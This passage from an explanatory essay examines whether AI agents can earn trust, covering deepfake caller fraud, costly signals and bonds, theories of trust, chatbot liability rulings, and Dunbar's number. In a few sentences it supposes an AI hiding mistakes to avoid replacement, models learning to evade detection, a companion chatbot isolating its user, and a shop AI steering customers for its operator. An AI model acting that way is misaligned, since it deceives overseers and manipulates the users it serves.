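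The employee believed that familiar people were on the call, and the fraudsters exploited trust that those people had earned, so the case is no evidence that an AI can build its own trust over video. It does show how much people can risk on recognising a face. Suppose that delaying a genuine request would have cost Arup $250,000. By Coleman's condition, the employee should have been more than 99% sure before paying, and a few minutes of checking would have been well worth it.

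Video calls have also become easier to fake. According to *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026), an attacker can now put someone else's face on a live call using a single public photo and a consumer graphics card.

### Call-backs, code words and meeting in person

Security advisers commonly recommend that a person who receives a request hang up and call the supposed requester on a number she already has. A fraudster who controls only the first call won't be on the other end. The check fails if she uses a number given during the first call.

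A code word works in a similar way. Two people agree on it in advance, so someone who has only recordings of their voices won't know it. It has to stay secret, and it doesn't help strangers. For the largest decisions, people can insist on meeting in person, which is slow and expensive but rules out a synthetic face.

Researchers are also developing ways to test the video itself. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* describes 108 live sessions in which people had to turn their heads, change expression or cover part of their face in response to random prompts. Some of these challenges helped expose face swaps, while others made little or no difference. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) describes a method that tracks where a caller seems to be looking, but it could wrongly flag people with a squint. Tests like these may stop working as fakes improve. A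 call-back would still work even if the fake were perfect, because it doesn't depend on how the caller looks or sounds.

These checks show who a caller is, not whether the caller is honest. An honest AI can pass most of them. If an agent says it works for a bank, a customer can call the bank to confirm. The customer and the agent can also agree on a code word. But if the customer insists on meeting in person, the bank can only send an employee, and she may then trust the employee rather than the AI.

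### Whether better fakes devalue honest calls

Tang and Groh's figures give a rough idea of how much a familiar-sounding voice is worth as evidence. Suppose that a message is equally likely to come from a colleague or an impostor, and that it sounds like the colleague. Real recordings of the same person matched 69% of the time and recordings of different people 26%. If the impostor uses his own voice, the probability that the message is genuine is therefore

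0.69/(0.69 + 0.26) ≈ 0.73

If he uses a clone, which matched 59% of the time, the probability is

0.69/(0.69 + 0.59) ≈ 0.54

That is barely better than the 0.5 she started with. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) points out that even a very close likeness does not prove that the person spoke. The calculation is too pessimistic for people who know each other well and too optimistic if clones keep improving.

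Good voice clones can also make people doubt real voices. Lavan and colleagues used the same 40 human recordings in two experiments. Listeners judged them to be human 81% of the time when the other voices were generic AI ones, but 62% when the others were clones. The researchers suggest that convincing clones made listeners second-guess themselves.

An AI that openly says what it is has less to lose from better voice and video fakes, because nobody needs its voice to prove that it is a particular human. But fraudsters can copy its voice or avatar too, and people who have grown wary of unknown callers may hang up before it can explain itself. The greatest harm would come if people moved important decisions back to face-to-face meetings. So better fakes probably lower the value of remote presence for honest AI, but mainly where people have no other way to check who is calling.

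### Comparing the same request across channels

An assessor can test whether a voice or a face makes people trust an AI more by having the AI make the same request in the same words by text, voice and video. The text version should be a live chat, because people agree less readily by email even when a human is asking. Human requesters should make the request in all three ways and also in person, to show how much the AI loses by not being physically present. A robot can make the in-person request for the AI, as long as the assessor reports its results separately.

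The request has to involve a real sacrifice, such as an hour of unpaid work or part of the participant's fee. The assessor should count who does the work or hands over the money, since many people who promise a favour never do it. Letting participants change their minds the next day also helps. If voice gets more agreement than text at first but the difference disappears overnight, people probably found it awkward to refuse and did not trust the AI any more than before.

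Participants should rate separately how human the requester seemed, how present it felt and how much they trusted it. If the first two ratings rise from text to video but people don't give more, the avatar has made the AI more lifelike without making people more willing to take a risk on it. The study also needs a large sample, because detecting a rise in agreement from 50% to 60% takes nearly 400 people per channel by the usual statistical standards, far more than most of these comparisons had.

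## Showing good faith with nothing to lose

An AI can have a good record, a warm manner and a convincing voice, and still lose nothing if it lets people down. One could argue from this that it cannot show good faith at all. On this view, people are right to trust someone only if that person would lose something by betraying them. An AI has no body, career or friends to lose, so it risks nothing by giving assurances, and they deserve no weight.

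The first premise is too strong, because people often behave well with nothing at stake. Many of the anonymous second players in Berg and colleagues' trust game gave back more than their partners had sent. Conscience can lead people to behave well when they have nothing to lose, and training might have the same effect on an AI. But ChatGPT, with no money of its own at stake, was generous in some of Dvorak and colleagues' games and not in others. People who can't find anything a system stands to lose therefore need other evidence of how it will behave.

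It is also unclear whether an AI has anything to lose. A developer can retrain, restrict or withdraw a model, but that punishes the model only if it has preferences about its own future, and nobody has established that it does. The company behind the model does have customers, money and a reputation to lose.

An assurance can be informative even when the speaker would lose nothing by lying. A navigation app risks nothing by sending a driver the wrong way, but she can believe its directions because nobody profits from her getting lost. An assurance stops being evidence when a liar would gain by giving the same one. An AI system can generate "I will never repeat what you tell me" just as easily if it is false. Having nothing to lose therefore makes an AI system's promises weak evidence when somebody could profit from breaking them, but it doesn't show that the system is untrustworthy.

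### Signals that a dishonest actor could not afford

The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 how an employer can learn something from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful. If able people find studying easier than others do, a hard enough degree will be worth the effort only to them. The same reasoning applies to honesty. Write B for what an actor gains if people believe it, c₁ for the signal's cost to a trustworthy actor and c₂ for its cost to an untrustworthy one. The signal separates the two when

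c₁ < B < c₂

Suppose two companies sell AI agents that prepare tax returns, and each new customer brings in $200 of profit. One company's agent makes a serious mistake in 2% of returns and the other's in 30%, but customers can't tell which is which. Each company could promise to pay $1,000 for any serious mistake. The promise would cost the careful company $20 per customer on average and the careless one $300, so only the careful company can afford to make it. A promise of $500 would cost the careless company $150, so both would make it and customers still couldn't tell them apart. Even the careful company would lose money on a promise above $10,000.

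A fraudster is harder to screen out because he may gain far more from being believed than an honest business does. If he expects to steal $50,000 from a customer, he will pay a $1,000 registration fee. To deter him, the signal has to cost him more than he expects to steal.

Many everyday signs of goodwill take time. Someone who sits with a sick friend gives up an afternoon, which a person who didn't care would rarely do. A chatbot can write a thousand sympathetic words in seconds, and doing so costs a fraudulent operator no more than a kind one. Making the chatbot slower or more expensive wouldn't help much, because it would affect both operators equally. The tax guarantee works because it costs more for companies whose agents make more mistakes.

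### Hostages and bonds

Rulers used to make their promises believable by handing over relatives as hostages. A guarantee is a milder form of hostage, something of value that one party puts in another's power for the same reason. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a company benefits from being open to lawsuits, because otherwise nobody could safely lend it money or sign a contract with it. An AI is not a legal person, so it can't make its own promises binding in this way, but its operator can.

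Oliver Williamson, another economist, applied the idea to trade between companies. A supplier that builds a factory to serve a single customer may demand a large deposit in case the customer leaves. But the supplier might then invent an excuse to keep it. The best hostage is therefore one that the giver values highly and the holder has little use for. Cash is useful to everybody, so it is safer with a neutral third party.

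How large a bond has to be depends on the chance of getting caught. If cheating would bring in t, and the cheat would lose the bond F with probability q, a selfish actor stays honest when

q × F ≥ t

An operator that could steal $10,000 and has an 80% chance of getting caught needs to post a bond of at least $12,500. If the chance is 25%, the bond must be at least $40,000.

A bond deters only someone who minds losing money. An AI agent may not, in which case the bond puts pressure on its operator, who can supervise the agent but may not fully control it. If the bond goes to the victim, it also reduces her loss, regardless of anyone's motives. In the earlier illustration of Coleman's condition, a trustor who could gain 20 or lose 80 needed to be 80% sure of the other party. If a bond gives her back 60 of the 80, she needs to be only 50% sure, even though the AI is no more trustworthy than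 before.

### What trust requires of the other party

Whether people could trust a bonded AI, or only rely on it, depends on which account of trust is right. The political scientist Russell Hardin wrote in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), as quoted by InterPARES Trust, that one person trusts another because she thinks he values their relationship and wants it to continue, which gives him a self-interested reason to look after her interests. Hardin called this encapsulated interest.

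An AI may not want any relationship to continue, but a company that sells subscriptions does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes a problem with relying on that kind of interest. A sexist employer treats the women who work for him well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He is trustworthy by Hardin's definition, but the women would disagree if they knew his reasons. Similarly, the maker of an AI companion has good reason to keep a user happy, but much less reason to have the companion tell her to spend the evening with her friends.

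The philosopher Karen Jones developed Baier's account, which requires good will. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Jones wrote in 1996 that people can trust only things with wills, in which she included companies and government bodies. She held that people can merely rely on machinery but can trust agents, whether "natural or artificial". On this view, an AI is not ruled out for being software, but it would have to be an agent and be moved by the thought that someone was counting on it.

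Requiring good will for trust raises problems. Patients can trust a doctor's professionalism without thinking she likes them, and a con man relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. Jones later gave up the theory, partly because a definition of good will broad enough to meet such objections would cover almost any positive motive. Katherine Hawley proposed instead that trusting someone means believing they have made a commitment and relying on them to keep it. An AI can produce the words of a commitment, but it is often unclear whether the AI or its operator has made one.

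*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) concludes that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. Ryan breaks trust into five parts: the trustor has confidence in the other party, thinks it competent, is vulnerable to it, could feel betrayed by it, and believes it has the right kind of motive, such as good will or a commitment to the relationship. In his view, AI can satisfy the first three but not the last two, because it feels nothing and cannot bear responsibility for what it does. He argues that if a robot chauffeur refused to run a red light when the passenger's wife urgently needed a hospital, the passenger might be disappointed but could not fairly accuse the robot of betrayal. Ryan also worries that calling AI trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the people who build and use it.

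Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, systems built for specific tasks, so it may not apply to today's general-purpose agents. He also accepts that people may trust organisations, which have no feelings of their own. He could argue that organisations differ from AI because they contain people who have feelings and can take the blame. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* reaches the same conclusion as Ryan about medicine, whereas *Keep Trusting* holds that trust in AI differs from trust between people but shares a conceptual core with it.

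In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen describes a kind of trust that doesn't require the trusted thing to have a motive, only that people rely on it without questioning whether it will work. A climber trusts her rope in this way when she stops thinking about whether it will hold. Nguyen and his spouse keep a shared shopping list on their phones, and whichever of them is at the shop buys what is on it without wondering who added each item. If something trusted in this way fails, people feel betrayed and not just disappointed, as they might when their own memory fails them.

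An AI could easily receive this kind of trust without having anything at stake. Nguyen doesn't offer it as a replacement for trust in another's good will, and he warns that people can be too quick to stop questioning a technology. Tallant (2019), in *You Can Trust the Ladder, But You Shouldn't*, agrees that people really do trust objects but thinks they are wrong to.

The disagreement affects what an assessor should look for. On Hardin's account, the assessor would look at who profits if the relationship continues, and on Ryan's, at the people who answer for the system. On Baier's view and Jones's early one, the assessor would look at whether the AI helps when nobody would reward it. Nguyen's account suggests counting how often users check the AI's work, although few checks could mean gullibility as easily as well-founded trust. Whichever account is right, a user who expects good will from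 a chatbot trusts it in the sense defined at the start, but Ryan would call her trust misplaced.

### Substitutes for a stake

Several arrangements can protect people who deal with an AI that has nothing to lose. They differ in who bears the loss if the AI lets a user down.

| Arrangement | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| Money in escrow | The operator, up to the deposit; the user beyond that |
| Insurance | The insurer, up to the policy limit, and its customers through their premiums |
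| Legal liability | The user until she wins her case, then the company |
| Threat of replacement | The user, though the developer may lose business |
| Inspection | The user, unless the inspector guarantees its findings |
| Public record | The first victims, though the operator may lose later customers |

With escrow, a neutral party holds the operator's money and pays the user if the AI breaks an agreed rule. Escrow suits failures that are easy to prove, such as a payment to the wrong account. It would be hard to use against a chatbot that gave slightly self-serving career advice, because nobody could easily show that the advice was wrong or what harm it had done.

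Insurance can also show what a well-informed outsider thinks of the system. An insurer that charges $50 to cover a $10,000 loss must expect to pay out on fewer than one policy in 200. Insured operators have less reason to be careful, so insurers usually make policyholders pay the first part of a loss. Insurers may also refuse to cover the risk. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) appeared alongside a headline about growing interest in AI exclusions, which are clauses that remove AI-related losses from a policy.

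The threat of replacement works on a human employee because he wants to keep his job. It is unknown whether it can work on an AI the same way, and a system that did want to avoid replacement would also have a reason to hide its mistakes. Replacement can still help through selection. If operators drop every model they catch cheating, the remaining models will tend to be more honest, or at least better at avoiding detection. Hardin thought that a threat could make conduct certain without creating trust. *Trust, Distrust, and Power* reports his view that trust does not apply when one person is holding a gun to another's head.

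Inspection is the one arrangement that may be easier with an AI than with a person. An inspector can read the AI's instructions and test it in the same situation thousands of times. Yan and colleagues did something like this with 20 language models, asking each to predict what share of the money a player in a trust game would return. They fed each answer into the next set of examples until the predictions settled, collecting 8,100 predictions per model. GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to how people behave, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted that players would return less than people do.

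To test whether these expectations predicted behavior, the researchers had GPT-4.1 play as the second player. Predictions based on its expectations had a correlation of 0.82 with the amounts it returned, but the correlation was 0.79 for a model that began by treating every rate of return as equally likely. The thousands of expectations therefore added little. The money was also imaginary. An inspector would learn more by observing the AI when it has a real opportunity to cheat and no sign that anyone is watching.

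A public record of complaints and failures gives an operator a reputation to lose, as long as the operator cannot edit the record or abandon its name. Like inspection, the record helps people decide whom to deal with but does not compensate those who have already suffered losses.

These arrangements don't necessarily create trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that beyond a certain point, the more someone monitors and constrains another party, the less she trusts it. A user with a full refund guarantee may give an AI access to her accounts without trusting its intentions. The arrangements could still allow trust to develop, because they let people deal with an AI long enough to see how it behaves when the protection runs out.

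### Holding companies to what their chatbots say

Courts have begun to decide who pays when a chatbot makes a false promise. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. According to another page of the website, they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,640.36, applied within days and received no refund.

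Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. In Nguyen's terms, Moffatt had taken an unquestioning attitude to the chatbot, and the tribunal found that reasonable. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

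A German court has since taken a similar view. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a case in which a cosmetic clinic's chatbot falsely told people that the clinic's two doctors were specialists in aesthetic medicine or surgery. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm found that the clinic was in control of the chatbot, because it had easily stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter. The court banned the claims but allowed an appeal. A consumer organisation had brought the case, and no patient received compensation.

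In June 2026 another German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. The court was not persuaded that users could check the summaries or knew better than to trust AI blindly, Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management. A court in Hamburg also held Grok's operator liable for the chatbot's false claim that an association received government funding, according to a summary in the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026).

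DLA Piper found no comparable US ruling as of June 2026. California's AB 316 already bars companies from arguing in their defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute whether it caused the harm or whether they could have foreseen it. In July, Claims Journal reported that a court had declined to dismiss a defamation suit against Google over its AI's statements, which means only that the case can go ahead. Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* proposes a broader rule that would treat AI agents as legal agents of whoever deploys them, so a company would be bound by a contract its AI signed, as it is when an employee signs one.

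These rulings give a company a stake in its chatbot's honesty, but they protect users unevenly. Moffatt waited 15 months for a decision about a few hundred dollars, and many people would have given up. Someone misled by an agent with no identifiable operator has nobody to sue. Liability also covers some kinds of betrayal better than others. A user can screenshot a false statement about a refund and calculate her loss, but she may be able to do neither if a companion chatbot slowly talks her out of seeing her friends.

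### Secrets that cannot hurt the teller

Friends often exchange secrets, which makes each vulnerable to the other and gives each more reason to be discreet. The secrets act as hostages, even if the friends don't think of them that way. Schelling imagined a harsher case, in which a kidnapper would like to release his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim can solve the problem by confessing to something shameful, so that each could ruin the other.

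A chatbot that says it feels lonely gives the user nothing she could use against it. Any system can generate the same confession, whatever its operator intends, so the confession fails the separating condition. It can still affect her feelings, as the self-disclosing replies in Kleinert and colleagues' experiment affected participants. Only the user is vulnerable, because her own secrets may be stored on a company's servers. An invented confession is therefore a fake signal, and it is a sign of bad faith if the operator designed it to get users to make real ones.

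Some true disclosures are more informative. An AI might tell a user that its operator earns a commission on the product it is recommending, or that it gets one in five questions of this kind wrong. Such statements can lose the operator a sale, and they hurt a manipulative operator more than an honest one, because manipulation depends on people not knowing about it. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people a chatbot's hidden instructions, its effect on their opinions fell by about half. An operator with no hidden aim would have had less to lose by showing its chatbot's instructions. The disclosure has to be checkable, though, or a dishonest operator could publish false instructions.

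The sociologist Sherry Turkle has long objected to machines that act as if they care. She thinks they can only pretend to empathise, because they have not lived a human life and have never lost anyone. *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, Gleick's review of Turkle's book *Artificial Intimacy*, highlights the claim that a program deceives people whenever it says "I". If that claim is right, a chatbot cannot exchange confidences honestly.

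The review contrasts this with the biologist Richard Dawkins, who treats the chatbot Claude as a friend. He would feel almost as embarrassed confessing something shameful to it as to a person, and he keeps his doubts about its consciousness to himself for fear of hurting its feelings. He behaves as though it had something to lose, yet Claude had told him it didn't know whether it had an inner life. Gleick compares his reaction to people's reactions to ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that mostly turned their own words into questions. Its inventor's secretary knew how it worked but still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. If such a simple program could prompt that reaction, feeling understood by a chatbot is poor evidence that it understands.

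A more modest reply to Turkle is that not all trust depends on shared experience, since a patient can trust a surgeon who has never been ill. The word "I" also doesn't deceive someone who knows that it refers to software, although "I missed you" might. Turkle's criticism seems strongest against AI companions, whose product is the appearance of caring, and weaker against an AI that helps with tax returns and doesn't claim to feel anything.

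### Whether something warm to everyone can take sides

Friends also do things for each other that they wouldn't do for just anyone. A chatbot that greets every user with the same enthusiasm shows no such partiality. In *Love for Believable AI*, Cochinescu (2026) proposes that "a system that cannot prefer cannot matter", as a design hypothesis rather than a finding. He argues that memory doesn't solve the problem, because it changes what a system knows about a user without changing whom it puts first.

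His solution is to make the system ration something. Every user gets a guaranteed minimum of attention, and users compete for a limited surplus, such as longer replies and messages that the AI sends unprompted. Each user's share depends on a weight

g = τ × (1 − e^(−d/12))

where d is the number of turns the user has taken in conversation and τ is a score between 0 and 1. A user with 40 turns and a score of 0.8 has a weight of about 0.77, while a newcomer with four turns and a score of 0.1 has about 0.03. If a third user has a weight of 0.25, the first gets roughly 73% of the surplus and the newcomer 3%.

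Cochinescu calls τ "trust", but it rises mainly with the length of the user's messages and never falls. The system would therefore favour whoever typed most, including someone who was becoming dependent on it. He tested the mechanism on constructed conversations, without human participants, and found that the first version's answers became less relevant when they drew on the relationship. Nobody yet knows whether users would feel preferred. They might object if they learned that a formula had given them the surplus, or that a stranger in greater need had received less.

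Taking a user's side doesn't require preferring her to other users. A defence lawyer may be equally polite to all her clients and equally willing to represent them, but in court she works for the one on trial. For most purposes, people probably need this kind of support more than they need to be preferred. Samson and Zaleskiewicz's participants sent as much money to an AI as to a human when they read that the AI wanted what was best for them, and nothing in the description suggested that it cared less about anyone else.

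An AI's operator may have interests that conflict with the user's. An assessor can create that conflict by asking a shop's AI about a product that a rival sells for less, or by asking a companion app whether to cancel the subscription. The assessor should also put the same questions to a copy of the model whose operator has no stake in the answer. If the shop's version steers people towards the more expensive product and the other copy doesn't, the AI is putting the shop's interests ahead of the customer's, even if it treats the customer warmly.

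## How many relationships one person can keep up

People have to divide limited time among their friends, and they can keep track of only so many people. The best-known estimate of how many relationships these limits allow is about 150, usually called Dunbar's number after the British anthropologist Robin Dunbar. It is an obvious point of comparison for an AI that talks to millions of people.

### From primate brains to 150

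Monkeys and apes maintain their relationships largely by grooming each other's fur. *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (Dunbar, 1992) proposed that the size of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, limits how many relationships an animal can keep track of. A group that outgrows the limit becomes unstable and begins to break up.

To compare species, he divided the volume of the neocortex by the volume of the rest of the brain. If C is this ratio and N is the average group size, the line that best fitted 36 genera of primates was

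log N = 0.093 + 3.389 log C

with logarithms to base 10. The human neocortex takes up about 1,006 of the brain's 1,252 cubic centimetres, so C is roughly 4.1 and N comes out at 148, as Dunbar (1993) reported in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*.

The human ratio is about 50% larger than that of any other primate, so the prediction extends the line well beyond the data. Dunbar gave a 95% confidence interval of 100 to 231, and other measures of brain size produced estimates from 108 to 249. The line also predicts an average, although people often quote 150 as a maximum.

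Dunbar then looked for human groups of about the predicted size. In nine hunter-gatherer and small farming societies with reliable counts, groups such as clans and villages averaged 148 people. The Hutterites, who farm communally in North America, split their communities at about 150, and a company in a modern army has 100 to 200 soldiers. But in the same kinds of society as the clans and villages, overnight camps averaged 38 people and tribes 1,155. Dunbar asked only whether some kind of group was consistently near 150, which is an easier test than predicting which kind would be.

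### Circles of 5, 15, 50 and 150

Later research divided the 150 into layers by how often people are in touch. *Layered Ego Networks in Email Communication* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard version, in which each layer includes the people in the smaller ones.

| Layer | People | Who they are | Contact at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support clique | 5 | Close family and best friends | Weekly |
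| Sympathy group | 15 | Close friends | Monthly |
| Affinity group | 50 | Wider friends, extended family, colleagues | Every six months |
| Active network | 150 | Everyone with a meaningful relationship | Yearly |

Telephone records support this pattern only partly. *Calling Dunbar's Numbers* (MacCarron, Kaski and Dunbar, 2016) grouped people's contacts by how often they called them. The innermost and outermost layers matched earlier studies well, but the ones in between varied a lot. In emails from the energy company Enron, Di Cursi and colleagues found stable inner circles, but the outermost layer they could recover had about 50 people. That may be because people don't use work email to write to all their friends.

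### The dispute over the number

Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, repeated the brain calculation with newer data and methods that account for similarities between related species. The table compares their results with Dunbar's original estimate and with estimates from the debate that followed.

| Analysis | Average human group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
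| Dunbar's original | 148 | 100–231 |
| Lindenfors and colleagues, Bayesian methods | 69–109 | 4–520 |
| Lindenfors and colleagues, generalised least squares | 16–42 | 2–336 |
| Dunbar and Shultz, one ordinary line through all primates | 82 | 55–120 |
| Dunbar and Shultz, a line for the ape group only | 152 | 71–195 |
| The critics, using a method Dunbar recommended, all primates | 290 | 226–372 |
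| The critics, same method, monkeys and apes only | 404 | 301–543 |

Lindenfors and colleagues concluded that naming any one number is futile because their intervals were so wide. Dunbar and Shultz, in *Four errors and a fallacy*, replied in 2023 that the critics had fitted the wrong line. Ordinary regression assumes that brain size is measured without error, which makes the line too flat. They also argued that primates fall into four bands, and that group size rises more steeply with brain size within each band than along a single line through all four. Because humans are at the far end of the scale, even a slightly flatter line predicts a much smaller group for them.

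Dunbar and Shultz also objected that the critics had reported the range for individual cases instead of the range for the average, which is narrower. This can explain only part of the difference. Using their own line through all primates, Dunbar and Shultz put the range for individual cases at 26 to 251, still far narrower than the critics' 4 to 520.

The critics had already answered some of these points in The Conversation, after an earlier reply from Dunbar. They objected that the bands ignore how species are related, and that each change of method or species produces a new "Dunbar's number". When they used the regression method he preferred, they got 290 or 404, not 150. Sorting species into bands before fitting the lines tends to improve the fit whether or not the bands are real. Even the line that Dunbar and Shultz favour is compatible with any average from 71 to 195.

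Brain size therefore doesn't settle how many relationships people can have, and counting them directly is more useful. Dunbar and Shultz cite 24 samples of personal networks and small communities, with averages from 72 to 250 and an overall mean of 154. Critics dispute that 150 is typical, and the number depends on which people are counted as relationships. In one study that Dunbar described in 1993, 40 people chose acquaintances who could help pass messages to 500 fictional strangers. They named 134 acquaintances on average, but the researchers estimated that a longer list of strangers would have raised that to about 250. A range of 100 to 250 is reasonable for an assessor to work with, as long as it isn't treated as a biological limit.

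### Memory and time

Time and memory separately limit how many relationships one person can keep up. Someone with unlimited time might still forget whose marriage had ended or who had fallen out with whom. It matters which limit applies, because an address book can help a person remember such details but doesn't give them more time to see people.

Dunbar's 1993 paper describes time as a serious obstacle to keeping up many relationships. Among monkeys and apes in stable groups, the percentage of the day spent grooming was about 0.287N − 0.8, where N is the group size. Members of a group of 148 would have to groom for 42% of the day, about twice as much as any primate seems able to manage. Dunbar suggested that language solved the problem, because people can talk while they work and can talk to several others at once. Gossip also lets them learn how someone behaves without watching them. About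 38% of the conversation he recorded in a university refectory concerned personal relationships.

Mobile phone records show that people with more contacts spend more time on calls, but *Time as a limited resource* (2013) found that the total levels off at around 100 to 150 contacts. Beyond that point, each new contact leaves less time for the others. The study covered customers of only one operator, so it missed many relationships, and it suggests that the cost of calls played a part as well as time and memory.

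Callers also gave most of their time to a few people, even though they could have called anyone on their list just as easily. Dunbar has estimated that people devote about 40% of their social time to the closest five and another 20% to the next ten. But Li, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Reflecting on Dunbar's numbers*, asked 906 people how they divided their energy among the layers and found large individual differences, even after explaining Dunbar's theory to them.

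### What a friendship costs in hours

Making a friend takes much more time than keeping one. Jeffrey Hall's estimates, mentioned earlier, combine adults who had recently moved house with students in their first weeks at university. Simply Psychology's *How many hours does it take to make a friend?* gives separate figures for each group, and the University of Kansas gives the combined ranges.

| Stage | 355 adults | 112 students | Combined estimate |
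|---|---|---|---|
| Casual friend | 94 hours | 43 hours | 40–60 hours |
| Friend | 164 hours | 57 hours | 80–100 hours |
| Good or best friend | 219 hours | 119 hours | Over 200 hours |

The combined figure for a casual friend is near the students' result, while the figure for a close friend is near the adults'. The adults had to recall their hours, and many had probably kept meeting after they became friends, which would make their totals too high. Both studies also left out friendships that failed, so neither shows how much time people spend on those before one succeeds.

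Closeness also depended on what people did together. Joking, serious conversation and catching up on each other's day brought people closer, whereas small talk about sport or television was associated with less closeness. Hours spent working together contributed less to closeness than leisure time did. A colleague of ten years may therefore know a lot about someone's competence without being a friend.

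### One person's year

If someone has T hours a year to socialise and each relationship takes h hours a year, she can keep up T/h relationships. According to Simply Psychology, the average person spends 41 minutes a day socialising, or about 249 hours a year. That probably leaves out a good deal of talk at meals and at work, so we also do the calculation for someone who has two hours a day, or 730 hours a year.

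| Time with each person | Hours per person per year | Relationships at 41 minutes a day | Relationships at two hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour a week | 52 | 4 | 14 |
| Half an hour a month | 6 | 41 | 121 |
| Half an hour twice a year | 1 | 249 | 730 |

People don't divide their time equally. If someone splits 249 hours a year according to Dunbar's shares, each of the closest five people gets about 20 hours, or 23 minutes a week. Each of the next ten gets five hours a year. The other 135 share the remaining 100 hours, or about 44 minutes each a year.

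Those 100 hours would also be enough for 600 ten-minute phone calls. If one short call a year could keep a relationship going, people would have time for far more than 150. Either they can't keep track of that many others, or they don't care to, or a yearly call isn't enough. Time limits close relationships much more tightly, because a ten-minute call can't replace 20 hours.

New friends take the most time. If she spends 50 hours a year on people she has just met, she can make about one casual friend a year by Hall's combined estimate, or one close friend every four years. Even if she spent all 249 hours each year on making close friends for 40 years, and none needed attention afterwards, she would end up with about 50.

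### How influential people get past the limit

A senator or the head of a large bank can call on thousands of people, although this arithmetic seems to rule that out. De Ruiter, Weston and Lyon (2011), in *Dunbar's number*, objected that brain size can't be the main explanation for how people form and manage complex groups. Lindenfors and colleagues quote them as saying that Dunbar ignored the customs and social structures people develop to make up for their limitations.

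Hiring staff is the most direct way to add hours. Suppose a senator has ten aides who each spend 1,000 hours a year talking to constituents, donors and officials. At half an hour a month per person, they can keep up about 1,670 relationships, compared with the 121 she could manage alone on two hours a day. An aide can also remind her before a meeting that a donor's daughter has just started college. But some of the trust goes to the aide, who may take it to another job. A donor may also feel cheated if he learns that the senator never read his letters.

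Institutions let people cooperate without knowing each other. Dunbar's 1993 paper describes research on 30 societies in which settlements of more than about 500 people held together only if they had enough officials. The Hutterites split their communities partly because peer pressure stops working in larger ones, and they would rather split than create a police force. Armies instead combine companies into larger units under a chain of command. An officeholder in such a structure can give instructions to thousands of strangers, but much of their cooperation is tied to the office and passes to the next holder.

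Introductions let a person draw on other people's relationships. If each of her 150 contacts knows 150 people, up to 22,500 people could be one introduction away. Even if four in five of those are duplicates, because friends tend to know each other, 4,500 remain. She doesn't have to spend any time on them until she needs one. The go-between puts his credibility behind her, as the neighbour did in Coleman's story of the hay baler, so he won't do it every week.

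A person can also keep many weak ties, acquaintances they rarely see. The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued in 1973 that these are especially useful for news and job leads, because acquaintances move in different circles and hear things that close friends don't. Acquaintances might pass on a name or answer a question, but few would lend a large sum at short notice.

None of this helps much with the innermost circle, since an aide can't sit with a sick friend on the senator's behalf. Di Cursi and colleagues' other archive contains the emails of a public figure with 4,299 contacts, who sent more than 20 times as many messages a day as the average Enron user. The usual cut-offs of weekly, monthly and yearly contact didn't separate this person's contacts into sensible layers, but layers appeared when the researchers raised the cut-offs to suit the volume of email. Because adjusting the cut-offs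 to the data makes layers easier to find, this is weak evidence for Dunbar's particular numbers. It does suggest that even someone with thousands of contacts favours some of them heavily.

### Comparing an AI with an organised person

The fairer comparison for an AI with a million users is a person who has staff, an office and many contacts willing to make introductions. The AI would come out far ahead of one person with 150 relationships, but so would any large bank. The hours and costs are different for a machine, but in both cases an assessor can ask how much attention the other person in each relationship gets, what they would do if asked for a favour, and whom they think they would be doing it for.

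If a donor stops taking a senator's calls when the aide he usually deals with leaves, his relationship was with the aide, but if he keeps giving to whoever holds the seat, it was with the office. When a company replaces or renames its AI model, an assessor can similarly check whether users still do for it what they did before the change.

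## Keeping up thousands of relationships at once

Time and memory limit a person to a few hundred relationships at most, but they hardly limit an AI. Its operator can start another copy of the model whenever a user wants to talk, so a thousand people can each have its full attention at once. It also answers as quickly at four in the morning as at noon.

A model usually doesn't change when somebody talks to it, so an app that offers continuity has to store notes about each user and give them to the model at the start of the next conversation. OpenAI's instructions for developers of voice apps explain how to open a new session with saved context. A database can hold notes on a million people as easily as on ten, and the cost comes from having the model read the notes and reply.

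### What 250 hours of conversation a day would cost

An AI that talked to 1,000 people for 15 minutes each, every day, would hold 250 hours of conversation daily. A person with two hours a day to socialise could talk to eight people for that long. Each user would get about 91 hours of conversation a year, roughly the time Hall found it takes to make a friend.

AI companies charge for text by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Suppose each conversation has 15 exchanges, and in each one the user writes 60 words and the AI 90, or about 80 and 120 tokens. The model also needs 4,000 tokens of instructions and notes about the user. It reads everything again before each reply, so over one conversation it reads

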